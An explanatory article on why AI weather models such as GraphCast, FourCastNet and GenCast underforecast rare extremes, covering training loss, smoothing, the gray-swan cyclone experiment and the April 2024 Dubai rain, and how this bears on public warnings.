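# How AI weather models fail on rare extreme events, and what that means for public warnings

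## How AI weather models learn, and how warnings use forecasts

An AI weather model is a neural network that forecasts the weather from patterns it learned from past data, without solving the equations of physics. A neural network is a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. Since about 2022, AI models have competed with physics-based models, which calculate the future state of the atmosphere from the laws of motion and heat. Weather services now run both kinds.

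AI models are usually more accurate than physics-based models on ordinary weather, and they cost far less to run. Dangerous weather is harder for them to forecast, and the worst storms, floods and heatwaves are scarce in the roughly four decades of past weather used to train them. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) list several studies in which AI models forecast extremes less well than physics-based ones, but they dispute what those studies prove. A forecast can come out too low for at least four reasons, which call for different remedies: the training data held too few examples, the training method rewarded an average, the data were wrong, or the test compared two forecasts that were never meant to be the same thing.

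### What a physics-based model does

Every global forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to its member states, receives around 800 million observations a day and makes about 60 million of them available to its forecasting system (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). Most observations come from satellites, which measure radiation rather than weather directly. Data assimilation combines the observations with a recent short-range forecast to produce the analysis, a physically consistent estimate of wind, temperature, humidity and pressure at every point of a grid covering the whole atmosphere.

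The model then steps the analysis forward in time. The equations for motion, energy and mass are too complex to solve exactly, so a computer approximates the solution one grid box at a time, according to the Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Weather forecasting models*. Each box holds a single value for each quantity. The encyclopedia gives the time step of ECMWF's high-resolution model as 7.5 minutes, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps.

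A physics-based model cannot directly represent anything smaller than a grid box. A single thundercloud may be narrower than that, so modellers use approximate formulas, called parameterisations, to estimate the combined effect of many such clouds on the box. Forecasts of heavy rain depend on these formulas, so physics-based models have trouble with it too. When ECMWF upgraded its model in May 2026, one of the main changes was to the formulas for convective rain, which falls from thunderstorms, because the old ones kept too much rain in one place (ECMWF, 2026).

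ECMWF's physics-based model is the Integrated Forecasting System, or IFS. It works on a grid of about 9 km with 137 vertical levels. Its single high-resolution forecast, HRES, was for years the mark that AI developers tried to beat. (The May 2026 upgrade removed HRES as a separate product, since it had become a duplicate of one of the forecasts in ECMWF's ensemble.)

### What an AI weather model does

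GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, is a useful example because later models keep most of its design. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that takes two states of the world's weather, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Each state consists of 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points, or some 235 million numbers in total. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back in as if it were an observed state. Forty of these six-hour steps produce a ten-day forecast.

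GraphCast computes its forecasts using 36.7 million parameters, with no equations of motion. Training sets the parameters roughly as follows. The computer picks a date from the archive, runs the network from that date's weather, and compares the prediction with the archive's record of the following hours. It summarises the difference as one number, the loss. Then it adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats with another date. Training took about four weeks on 32 specialised chips. The trained network produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one chip, whereas HRES needed about an hour on a supercomputer.

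Nearly all these models still start from an analysis that a physics-based system produced, so changes to that system can make their forecasts worse. ECMWF's upgraded physics-based system, the IFS, produced analyses with slightly different statistical properties. When engineers started the existing version of ECMWF's own AI model from them in 2026, its errors in near-surface temperature grew by up to 20%, as Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. Training the model further on samples of the new analyses removed nearly all of the added error. Forecasting directly from observations is possible, and ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a real-time trial, but it is not yet standard practice.

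### ERA5, the common textbook

Almost all AI weather models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past global weather. ECMWF made it by running one fixed version of its model and data assimilation over decades of old observations, so that the record is complete and stays consistent even when the forecasting system improves. ECMWF's *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026) gives ERA5's span as 1940 onwards and its grid spacing as 31 km. Developers have mostly used training data from 1979 onwards, around when modern satellite observation began. GraphCast learned from the years 1979 to 2017.

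ERA5 has two weaknesses that matter for extremes. The first is its coarse grid, with boxes 28 km on a side. If a cloudburst drops 200 mm on a patch 5 km square and the rest of the box stays dry, the box average is about 6 mm. The second is that its rainfall values are generally unreliable. Lam and colleagues left rain out of their scoring because of known biases in those values, and a network trained on them learns the biases too. The successor, ERA6, will have a 14 km grid, but ECMWF doesn't expect to publish the first part until towards the end of 2027.

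### The main models, and how good they are on ordinary weather

AI weather models produce either a single (deterministic) forecast, which gives one predicted value for each place and time, or an ensemble, which is a set of forecasts for the same time. The spread of the ensemble gives probabilities. For example, if 10 of 50 members predict more than 100 mm of rain in a valley, the forecast probability is 20%. Physics-based forecasting has the same two types, and HRES is a single forecast while the IFS ensemble has 50 members.

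| Model | Developer | Type of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | Google DeepMind | Single, 10 days |
| Pangu-Weather | Huawei | Single |
| FuXi | Fudan University | Single |
| AIFS Single | ECMWF | Single |
| AIFS ENS | ECMWF | Ensemble, 15 days |
| GenCast | Google DeepMind | Ensemble, 15 days |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google DeepMind | Ensemble, 15 days |
| WeatherNext 3 | Google DeepMind and Google Research | Ensemble, 15 days |

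The first three models are now old. ECMWF stopped running GraphCast and Pangu-Weather in May 2026, but much of the research on extremes concerns them. ECMWF put its own two models into daily operation in 2025, AIFS Single in February and AIFS ENS in July.

Lam and colleagues compared GraphCast with HRES on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time (how far ahead a forecast is made), and GraphCast had the smaller error on 90% of them. In *GenCast*, Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) reported that their ensemble model beat the IFS ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 such combinations in a test on the weather of 2019. Wessel and colleagues found that, for temperature over land three days ahead in 2022, GenCast improved on the raw IFS ensemble by 17% and WeatherNext 2 by 25%. But few services use the raw ensemble, and a standard statistical correction alone improved the IFS by 14%,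 so the AI models' lead over the corrected physics-based forecast was much smaller.

WeatherNext 3 is the newest of the group. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) report in *WeatherNext 3* that its errors for the upper atmosphere are about 5% lower than WeatherNext 2's, which is equivalent to about six hours of extra lead time. Over six weeks of July and August 2026, it also beat AIFS ENS by about 10% in the first forecast week. The team scored its rain probabilities only for amounts up to 4 mm in six hours, roughly the rain of a wet afternoon, because there were too few heavier falls for a reliable result. They left extreme rain to future work. The best published scores for the best current model therefore give little indication of how well it forecasts rain heavy enough to flood a town.

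### Why rare events count for little in training

Many single-forecast models, including GraphCast and AIFS Single, train on squared error, the squared difference between forecast and truth averaged over all places and times. This training doesn't concentrate on extremes, even though squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

Suppose a model is trained on 10,000 forecast cases. In 9,999 of them the weather is ordinary and the squared error is 1. In the remaining case the forecast misses an extreme by 20 units, for a squared error of 400. The extreme makes up less than 4% of the total squared error of 10,399. A change to the model's parameters that halved the miss to 10 units would cut that case's squared error to 100, lowering the total by 300. A different change that cut the squared error of the ordinary cases by 3% would also lower the total by about 300. Training therefore favors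 neither change over the other, although the first might decide whether a town gets a warning and nobody would notice the second.

Improvements on extremes are also harder to find than improvements on ordinary days. If one example in 10,000 is extreme, a small gain on ordinary days is supported by 9,999 examples and a better forecast of the extreme by only one. A parameter change that helps with that one storm may well not help with others. The training data may not contain even one example. An event with a yearly chance of 1 in 50 at some place has about a 45% chance of never happening there in the 39 years of data GraphCast learned from. For a 1-in-100-year event, the figure is 68%. A network shares its parameters across the globe, so it can learn something about one region from a flood in another, but experiments are needed to show how far this helps with weather that is missing from the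 data altogether.

Developers also weight each variable in the loss, which has to combine quantities as different as wind and rain. AIFS Single gives near-surface temperature a weight of 1 and total rainfall a weight of 0.025 (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025, *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*). The team chose the weights by experiment, mainly to balance the variables that the model feeds back into itself at each step. Rain is only an output, so an error in it does not affect the next step of the forecast. The low weight makes sense for the forecast as a whole, but in training a rain error has one-fortieth as much influence on the model's parameters as a temperature error of the same standardised size.

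### Smoothing: why the best average forecast has no peaks

AI weather models underestimate extremes partly because extremes are rare in the training data. Training a model to minimize squared error also causes this, even when the data contain plenty of extremes.

Suppose that on a certain kind of day, three days ahead, nobody can tell whether a storm will stall over a valley. There is a 10% chance that it does and drops 200 mm, and a 90% chance that it moves on and leaves 10 mm. The network has to give one number. If it gives *f*, its expected squared error is

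0.1 × (200 − *f*)² + 0.9 × (10 − *f*)² = 3,249 + (*f* − 29)².

The expected squared error is lowest at *f* = 29, the average of the two outcomes weighted by their chances, although neither outcome brings 29 mm of rain. Forecasts of 10 mm and 200 mm score worse, at 3,610 and 32,490. If the local warning threshold is 100 mm, the forecast stays far below it on every such day, including the one in ten on which the valley floods. It would cross the threshold only if the chance of the stalled storm rose above about 47%.

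This loss of sharp peaks is called smoothing. The network in the example has made no mistake. It has learned the odds perfectly, from as many storms as anyone could want, and the peak vanishes all the same. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, make the general point that even a perfect forecast of the average will fall short when one looks only at the events that turned out extreme. (Absolute error, the obvious alternative to squared error, would do worse here. It favours the median, which is 10 mm.)

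HRES, a single physics-based forecast, follows one possible course of the weather, so in the valley it would show either about 10 mm or about 200 mm. If we treat it as a random draw from those two outcomes, its expected squared error is 6,498, exactly double that of the smooth forecast. But it shows a flood on one day in ten, though quite possibly the wrong one. A ranking by squared error still favors the smooth forecast, which can never show the flood.

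Smoothing grows with lead time because the range of possible outcomes widens. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts became blurrier further ahead. They also found that training it over more steps, up to three days, improved its long-range scores but encouraged the blur. Averaging can also weaken forecast winds, because opposing directions cancel. If a gale of 30 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the west or the east, the average wind is zero. Price and colleagues found that GraphCast's wind speeds were much too low overall.

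Moldovan and colleagues compared rain forecasts from the pre-operational version of AIFS with European weather station measurements for 2023. The model forecast falls of under 1 mm too often and falls of more than 10 mm too rarely, as one would expect from averaging. The researchers suggest smoothing as a cause but also point to the model's grid, which is coarser than that of the IFS. The comparison can't separate the two.

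### How ensembles avoid the average

An ensemble can show several possible outcomes instead of one number. In the valley, a good 50-member ensemble would have about 5 members with 200 mm and 45 with 10 mm. The average is still 29 mm, but the forecaster can also see the five members with 200 mm.

The IFS ensemble produces different forecasts by running the physics from slightly different starting states. AI models need a source of randomness inside the network. GenCast begins each step with random noise and refines it, in repeated passes, into a plausible weather state that follows from the previous two. Different noise produces a different ensemble member. Price and colleagues show the result for Typhoon Hagibis, which struck Japan in October 2019. Individual GenCast members remained sharp even fifteen days ahead, while the average of all 50 was blurred and looked much like GraphCast's single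 forecast.

*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the quicker method used by WeatherNext 2. Each ensemble member gets its own short list of random numbers, which slightly alters the network's behaviour everywhere at once, and the members come from four separately trained networks. The networks are trained on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead of squared error. For an ensemble, the CRPS is the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between one member and another. Members far from the outcome make the score worse, and the second term keeps the members from all converging on one value. AIFS ENS is trained on a score from the same family.

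In the valley, a forecast that puts 10% on 200 mm and 90% on 10 mm has an expected CRPS of 17.1 mm (lower is better). A flat forecast of 10 mm gets 19 mm, and the smooth forecast of 29 mm gets 34.2 mm. The first forecast scores best because it states the true probabilities. CRPS is called a proper score because a forecaster can get the best average score only by doing this. A forecast has good calibration when its stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that rain follows on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast.

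Training on CRPS therefore deals with smoothing but not with the scarcity of extremes. For a forecast of a single value, the CRPS is the size of the error, without squaring. Across the 10,000 cases, the extreme contributes 20 units out of 10,019, or 0.2% of the total, compared with almost 4% under squared error. Only tests on real events can show whether AI ensembles forecast extremes well despite this.

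### From forecast to warning

A model's output is not a warning. Between the two stand several steps, usually in the hands of a national weather service.

Rasp and colleagues estimate that global forecasts become available roughly seven hours after their nominal start time, so the first six hours of a forecast have already passed before anyone can use it. The service usually corrects the raw numbers for known local errors. Forecasters then compare the models with each other and with the latest observations, and judge what is likely to happen in each district.

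The weather service compares the forecast with a threshold, such as 100 mm of rain in a day or a certain probability of exceeding that amount. If the forecast crosses the threshold, the service or a civil protection agency sends an alert by phone, radio or siren. The people who receive it then have to understand it, believe it and act on it. A warning can fail at any of these steps, and even a perfect forecast doesn't help if people don't act on the warning. ECMWF tells forecasters in its user guide that "a good forecast that is not trusted is a worthless forecast."

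Forecasts and warnings can fail in two ways. A miss is a dangerous event that came without a warning, or for which the forecast stayed below the threshold. A false alarm is a warning, or a forecast above the threshold, with no event after it. Suppose the storm stalls on 10 of 100 days like the one in the valley. A service that relies on the smooth forecast of 29 mm never issues a warning, so it has 10 misses and no false alarms. A service that warns whenever the ensemble shows at least a 10% chance of 100 mm issues a warning on all 100 days, so it has no misses and 90 false alarms.

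Neither record is very good, and no choice of threshold will produce a good one, because the forecast is the same on all 100 days. A more useful model would give higher probabilities on the days when flooding is more likely. If it gave a 60% chance on 15 of the days and about 1% on the other 85, and floods occurred as often as forecast, warning on those 15 days would catch nine of the ten floods, with six false alarms.

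The best threshold depends on the losses from each of the two errors. Price and colleagues use a standard rule: prepare whenever the probability of the event exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparing would prevent. If relief supplies cost a twentieth of the losses they prevent, any chance above 5% is enough, and the valley should prepare on all 100 days. That may be sound advice for a warehouse manager, but the rule leaves out how people respond to repeated public warnings. After 90 false alarms, they may not move for the next warning.

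## Cyclones removed from the training data, and Dubai's rain in April 2024

When an AI weather model forecasts a strong storm too weakly, the forecast alone doesn't show whether the cause is missing examples, smoothing or flawed training data. One way to separate these explanations is to remove the strong storms from the training data, leave everything else the same, and see what changes. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) did this for tropical cyclones, which are called hurricanes in the Atlantic and typhoons in the western Pacific.

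Lin and Emanuel introduced the term "gray swan" to climate science in 2016 for an extreme event that is physically possible but nobody has yet observed. Because AI models learn from their training data, Sun and colleagues use the term for possible events that are rarer and stronger than any in that data. These events are out-of-distribution, meaning outside the range of the training data.

There was some reason to hope that a model could cope with gray swans, because weak and strong cyclones obey the same physics. A network that had learned how pressure and wind develop together in weak cyclones might apply that relationship to strong ones. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an older, much simpler test with a discouraging result. Scher and Messori (2019) trained a network on the Lorenz equations,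 a three-variable model of chaos. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly after training on all of its behaviour, but when the researchers cut one region out of the training data, it did very badly there.

### Five training sets and 25 models

The cyclone experiment used FourCastNet, an AI weather model from 2022 whose code Nvidia publishes. FourCastNet has the same 28 km grid and six-hour time steps as GraphCast, but it describes the atmosphere at each grid point with only 20 numbers, while GraphCast uses 227. Sun and colleagues chose it because it was the first leading model that outsiders could train, and because training it takes far less computing power than training GraphCast. Each training run took about a week on four high-end graphics processors, and the experiment needed 25 runs.

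The team measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa). For each six-hourly snapshot of the world's weather in ERA5 from 1979 to 2015, the researchers found the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics. A value below 988 hPa roughly indicates a cyclone of Category 3 or higher on the five-step scale for hurricane winds. The team removed every snapshot below that threshold, along with those just before it, which took out a quarter of the training data.

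They prepared five training sets and trained five models on each, starting every model from different random parameters so that no result would depend on one lucky or unlucky run.

| Training data | What the team removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | Fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | A quarter of the snapshots, but none with a strong cyclone | Similar to the complete version |
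| No strong cyclones | All snapshots with a Category 3–5 cyclone | Strengthening stalls, and pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the western Pacific | Snapshots with a Category 3–5 cyclone there | Pacific storms strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |
| No strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | Snapshots with a Category 3–5 cyclone there | Atlantic storms strengthen, many to well below 970 hPa |

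The test storms were 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. The team treated these as Category 5. It ran every model from 51 slightly different starting states for each storm, for a total of 5,100 forecasts per training set. One round of forecasts began a day before the storm reached 988 hPa, and another began a day after, when the storm was already stronger than anything in the reduced training data.

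### What happened to the strongest storms

In 2023, Hurricane Lee strengthened extremely fast, with winds rising by 140 km/h in 24 hours. The models with complete training data and those with random removals predicted this about a day late, and almost all of their 255 forecasts (five models, 51 starting states) took Lee below 970 hPa. All the forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening from the start and then slowly recovering, with the pressure above 980 hPa for the whole five days. They predicted a moderate Category 3 hurricane, while the real storm reached Category 5.

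The same thing happened across the 20 storms. When the forecast began early, the models trained without strong cyclones had some skill for the first day. As the real storm's pressure fell below 988 hPa, the forecast storm almost stopped strengthening. When the forecast began late, from a storm already beyond the training range, the models weakened it towards the pressures they had been trained on. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

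The agreement among the Lee forecasts is probably the worst part for anyone issuing warnings. Forecasters usually treat a narrow ensemble as a sign of confidence. All 255 forecasts, from five separately trained models, missed the hurricane's strength, and a forecaster would have had no reason to doubt them based on their spread.

The models trained without strong cyclones predicted storm tracks about as well as the model trained on the complete data. Large-scale winds steer cyclones, and those winds are common, so the training data still had plenty of examples of them. A forecast can therefore get a storm's location and timing right and still be badly wrong about how dangerous it is.

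### Why the usual scores missed the fault

The models trained without strong cyclones scored about the same as the others on ordinary weather. Sun and colleagues measured the typical size of the errors and how well the forecast pattern of highs and lows matched the real one, both globally and in the tropics. They also found little difference for Category 1 and 2 cyclones, which remained in the training data.

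A rough calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose a forecast has the pressure 20 hPa too high across a storm core 400 km wide, and is typically wrong by 3 hPa everywhere else. The core covers about one four-thousandth of the Earth's surface, so its error raises the global root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) from 3 hPa to about 3.02 hPa. That difference is too small to notice when comparing two models, and it disappears on days without such a storm.

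So a developer could remove every strong cyclone from the archive, train a model, and find nothing wrong on the standard benchmarks. The benchmark results in the previous section are real, but they can't show whether a model is safe to rely on for a storm outside its training data.

### Why missing examples were the cause

All 25 models have the same design and training method, so any smoothing the method causes should affect all of them. They all learned from ERA5, and the team scored them against ERA5 on the same test, so a flaw in that dataset can't explain why one version fell so far behind another.

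The models trained without strong cyclones also had less training data, and the random removals control for this. Those models also lost a quarter of their data, with the same spread over the seasons, but still forecast Category 5 storms about as well as the complete version. (Strong cyclones make up about a third of the snapshots in their training set instead of a quarter, which gives them a slight advantage.) The other models failed because they lacked examples of strong tropical cyclones. Giving rare examples more weight in training wouldn't have helped, since there were none to weight, so researchers want to add simulated storms to the training data.

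Sun and colleagues also tested whether the failing models had simply learned less physics. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the wind circling a tropical cyclone comes close to a simple balance:

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *V* is the speed of the wind around the centre, *r* the distance from the centre, *Z* the height of a surface of equal pressure, *g* gravity and *f* a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. The left side is the inward push from the low pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the circling motion and the Earth's rotation. Cyclones in ERA5 keep this balance at every distance from the centre. In forecasts from both the complete version of the model and the one trained without strong cyclones, the balance broke down within about 200 km of the centre. The complete version could still forecast a Category 5 storm. Forcing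 a model's forecasts to satisfy the balance, a popular suggestion for improving AI forecasts of extremes, might therefore do little for storms it has no examples of.

The experiment doesn't explain why even the version trained on the complete data made the strongest storms somewhat too weak. The cause could be the storms' rarity, smoothing or both.

### How far the cyclone result reaches

The test was harsher than real life in one way, because the models had to forecast Category 5 cyclones after training on nothing stronger than Category 2. A record-breaking cyclone next year would be only a little stronger than the strongest in the archive, which holds many Category 4 and 5 storms. But the forecasts stalled near 988 hPa, at the edge of the training data, and got little more than 8 hPa past it. That is some reason to worry about forecasts of cyclones only slightly stronger than the record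 as well, although the experiment didn't test them.

The test also takes its storms from ERA5, which makes intense cyclones too weak. In ERA5, the average real Category 5 storm doesn't reach the 970 hPa limit. More than 20 cyclones worldwide had Category 5 winds between 2018 and 2023, but the test includes only those whose pressure fell low enough in the dataset. The experiment therefore compares what models can learn from ERA5, and its pressure errors aren't an estimate of the errors to expect in a real hurricane forecast.

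The results may also depend on the choice of model. FourCastNet is old for this field and produces single forecasts. Sun and colleagues got a range of forecasts by varying the starting states and retraining the network, whereas GenCast and WeatherNext 2 learn to produce a range of outcomes. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness, since nearly all of them learn by fitting the step from one state of the atmosphere to the next. This is a reasonable guess, which they worded more cautiously in the published paper than in the preprint. The preprint, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2024), warned that AI models "will fail" to forecast extremes without precedent anywhere in the world. In the published paper, they wrote that the models "might fail" and called for similar experiments on other kinds of extreme weather.

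Messori and colleagues searched the literature in October 2026 and found 73 peer-reviewed studies that compare AI and physics-based forecasts of extremes. Only a handful deal explicitly with record-breaking events, and almost all of those evaluate single-forecast models trained to minimize squared error. Few independent studies have tested the newer AI ensembles on such events.

### Strong storms in one ocean help in another

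The training data without strong tropical cyclones still included low pressure. The team left in winter storms from the middle latitudes, where pressure often falls below 988 hPa, but these storms didn't help the models forecast strong tropical cyclones.

A tropical cyclone gets its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its strongest winds blow close to the centre. A mid-latitude storm gets its energy from the contrast between warm and cold air, and its winds are arranged differently. Wind rises sharply as pressure falls in the tropics, whereas very low pressure in the middle latitudes quite often comes with light wind. Because a network takes in all its variables together, a North Atlantic winter storm with a pressure of 970 hPa is a poor guide to a typhoon with the same pressure.

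The models did much better when their training data still included similar storms from other oceans. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the western Pacific only, then tested the models on 13 Category 5 typhoons there. The models forecast all 13 to strengthen, even when the storm at the start of the forecast was already stronger than any in their training data for that ocean. For three of the 13, they did about as well as the version trained on complete data. On Atlantic hurricanes, the models trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also beat the version trained without strong cyclones from any ocean.

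The authors found this encouraging and a little surprising. FourCastNet's inputs indirectly indicate location, through features such as terrain, so the network could have learned separate rules for each ocean, but apparently it didn't, or not entirely. The models were still less accurate than the version trained on all the data, perhaps because they had fewer strong storms to learn from. The western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the strong-cyclone data and the North Atlantic for only about 9%, so the Pacific test is the harder of the two.

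The experiment separates extrapolation from translocation, which are easy to confuse. Extrapolation means forecasting an event stronger than any similar event in the training data, by learning from weaker ones. Translocation, the paper's term for transfer between regions, means forecasting an event that is unprecedented in one place by learning from equally strong events of the same kind elsewhere. FourCastNet showed a fair amount of translocation but, for cyclones, hardly any extrapolation. Forecasting a local record may require only translocation if the training data include equally strong events of the same kind from other regions, but it requires extrapolation if they don't.

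### Dubai, 16 April 2024

In April 2024 a low-pressure system over the Persian Gulf, fed by moist air from the Indian Ocean, brought the United Arab Emirates its heaviest rain on record. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, written by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier for ECMWF, reports that Dubai Airport measured 144 mm in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth, and that the highest reading in the country was 259.5 mm. Five people died, and insured losses were about $3 billion.

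The University of Chicago researchers who ran the cyclone experiment examined how three AI weather models handled the Dubai storm. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the rain amounts as averages over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city.

| Source | Highest 12-hour rain around Dubai |
|---|---|
| ERA5, highest from 1979 to 2021 | 33 mm |
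| ERA5, 16 April 2024 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | More than 40 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | More than 50 mm |
| AIFS Single, 5 days ahead | More than 50 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | About 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

GraphCast was trained on weather up to 2017. In that period this area never had more than 33 mm of rain in 12 hours, but GraphCast's forecast five days ahead exceeded that by more than half. Its total for the three days of the storm was about 10% too low, and AIFS Single's was about 15% too low. All three models predicted the timing to within 6 to 12 hours. AIFS Single also gave a useful forecast seven to eight days ahead.

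These amounts are far below the 144 mm at the airport, partly because they cover 12 hours instead of 24, and partly because they average a patchy storm's rain over 10,000 square kilometres. ERA5 also tends to represent rain poorly. Sun and colleagues deliberately scored the models against ERA5 because a model trained on ERA5's rain can at best be expected to reproduce it. That makes sense for a study of what the models had learned, but it doesn't show how useful the forecasts would have been for a particular street in Dubai.

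The AI models also didn't need to be better than physics-based ones to get this storm right. Magnusson and colleagues found that from 6 April onwards, ten days before the flood, the average of the physics-based IFS ensemble matched or exceeded the highest value in ECMWF's reference set of forecasts for past years. ECMWF was already running an early version of its AI model, AIFS, which picked up the extreme one to two days later than the ensemble did. AIFS forecast smoother rain with lower local peaks, although its highest value in the region still exceeded 100 mm in 24 hours. ECMWF afterwards ran an experimental AI ensemble on a very coarse grid for the same case, and it was about a day and a half behind. Sun and colleagues did not compare their results with physics-based forecasts, so their study shows that AI models can forecast a local gray swan but not that they do it better.

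### Where the Dubai forecast came from

GraphCast might have extrapolated from weaker rainstorms near Dubai or drawn on heavier ones elsewhere. The researchers searched ERA5 between 20 and 50 degrees north for mid-latitude storms from November to April that brought more than 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, excluding any rain connected with tropical cyclones. They found many, and the heaviest brought 126 mm. Neither the low-level wind nor the humidity over Dubai was unprecedented by itself. Their combination, a very strong northward flow of moisture, was new for Dubai but had occurred in such storms elsewhere.

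The team then looked at which parts of the world influence GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai. They worked backwards through the network to calculate how much the forecast would change if the input at each point changed slightly. Nearby weather mattered most, as expected, but the forecast for six hours ahead also responded to inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific. Weather can't travel that far in six hours, since even sound covers only about 6,500 km in that time.

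That finding is weak evidence, because GraphCast's forecast can depend on today's conditions over the Pacific even if the model learned nothing from a Pacific storm decades ago. A more obvious route for the learning is that GraphCast uses the same parameters everywhere, so what it learns in one region can affect its forecasts in another. The paper makes both points.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers gave GraphCast further training on weather from 2008 to 2017, after capping the rain in Dubai-type storms at 15 mm per six hours, so that no 12-hour total could exceed 30 mm. They left the data unchanged within a box of five degrees around Dubai. GraphCast's forecast peak for 16 April 2024 dropped from more than 50 mm to slightly above 30 mm, whereas the change should have made no difference if the model had been extrapolating from Dubai's own history. The retrained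 model still predicted the right pattern of winds and pressure, and its global scores on 72 other dates in 2024 hardly changed.

GraphCast's rain forecast for Dubai clearly depends on what the model learned from storms in other places. It is harder to say whether GraphCast could have forecast the rain without them, because the team left the storms in the training data and capped their rain at 30 mm. Even a model that could extrapolate might have learned from this data that such storms never produce more than 30 mm. A clean test would be to remove the storms and retrain GraphCast from scratch, as the team had done with FourCastNet, but that was too expensive. The team accepts that it hasn't ruled out some extrapolation.

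If the explanation is right, it is good news for places with short or patchy weather records, provided their worst weather resembles something that has already happened elsewhere. Messori and colleagues draw the similar lesson for researchers that an event that breaks a local record is not necessarily new to a model trained on global data.

### An unusually predictable storm

GraphCast did much worse on other heavy rain. Sun and colleagues examined the five wettest storms of the same type from 2020 to 2023, each with about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours at its wettest point. GraphCast's forecasts five days ahead peaked at between 30 and 60 mm. For one of the five, which hit Florida in December 2023, the forecast peaked at about 60 mm, compared with 90 mm in ERA5. None of these storms was a gray swan, because the training data included a fall of 126 mm.

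The researchers take this as a further sign that GraphCast can't extrapolate, because a model that has trouble within the range of its training data is unlikely to do well outside it. However, the comparison is slightly biased against the model because the researchers chose the five storms that turned out to be the wettest. Picking test cases by their outcome favours forecasts that run too high, a bias that Messori and colleagues warn about.

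The forecast for Dubai may have come out so well partly because the storm's large-scale pattern was so predictable, which Magnusson and colleagues call extraordinary. From 9 or 10 April, the IFS ensemble's average for Dubai held steady at 70 to 80 mm in 24 hours, while the highest value in the reference set of past forecasts was below 25 mm. The average was extreme even though the local details remained very uncertain, with individual members still ranging from 20 to almost 200 mm on the last day. A model trained to predict the average will forecast a flood when most of the possible outcomes are floods. Smoothing distorts the forecast most when a flood is one unlikely outcome among many dry ones, as in the earlier valley example.

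FuXi's results show that smoothing still mattered. Its forecast five days ahead was about 25 mm, below the maximum for Dubai in the training data, but its forecast one day ahead was 44 mm, well above that maximum. The training data were the same in both cases, so a lack of examples can't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues attribute it mainly to smoothing. Neural networks tend to learn broad patterns more readily than fine ones, and FuXi's training makes this worse by rewarding low errors many days ahead. Its rain fields lose fine detail much faster than GraphCast's as the lead time grows.

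One well-forecast storm can't show how often AI models will forecast such storms well, and an AI model did less well on a flood in China. In July 2021, rain in Henan province broke China's record for a single hour. Messori and colleagues report on a comparison by Li and Zhao (2026), in which GraphCast captured the large-scale weather behind the flood and placed the rain more accurately than HRES did. But GraphCast forecast too little rain in total, even when the forecast started as the event began, and HRES was closer on the amount.

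## Record heat, cold and wind in 2020: AI models against a physics-based model

Dubai and Henan are single storms, and judging the models more generally takes thousands of cases. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected the occasions in 2020 when temperature or wind over land broke the records from the AI models' training period. They then compared how well the physics-based model HRES and three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, forecast them.

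### What counted as a record

The team defined records separately for each grid cell and calendar month, using ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. For a cell in July, the record temperature was the highest of 4,836 values, four a day over 39 Julys. Any higher value in July 2020 counted as a heat record. Cold records were based on the lowest temperature, and wind records on the highest wind speed. They left out Antarctica, where some AI models behaved oddly, and checked the remaining 244,450 land cells at midnight and noon UTC every day of the year.

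The 2020 data contain 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Even heat records, the most common kind, occurred in only about one in 1,100 of the roughly 179 million combinations of cell and time. A single heatwave that covers 500 cells for three days can produce as many as 3,000 records, so the counts do not represent separate events. The data include the Siberian heatwave of early 2020 and the American heatwave of that August.

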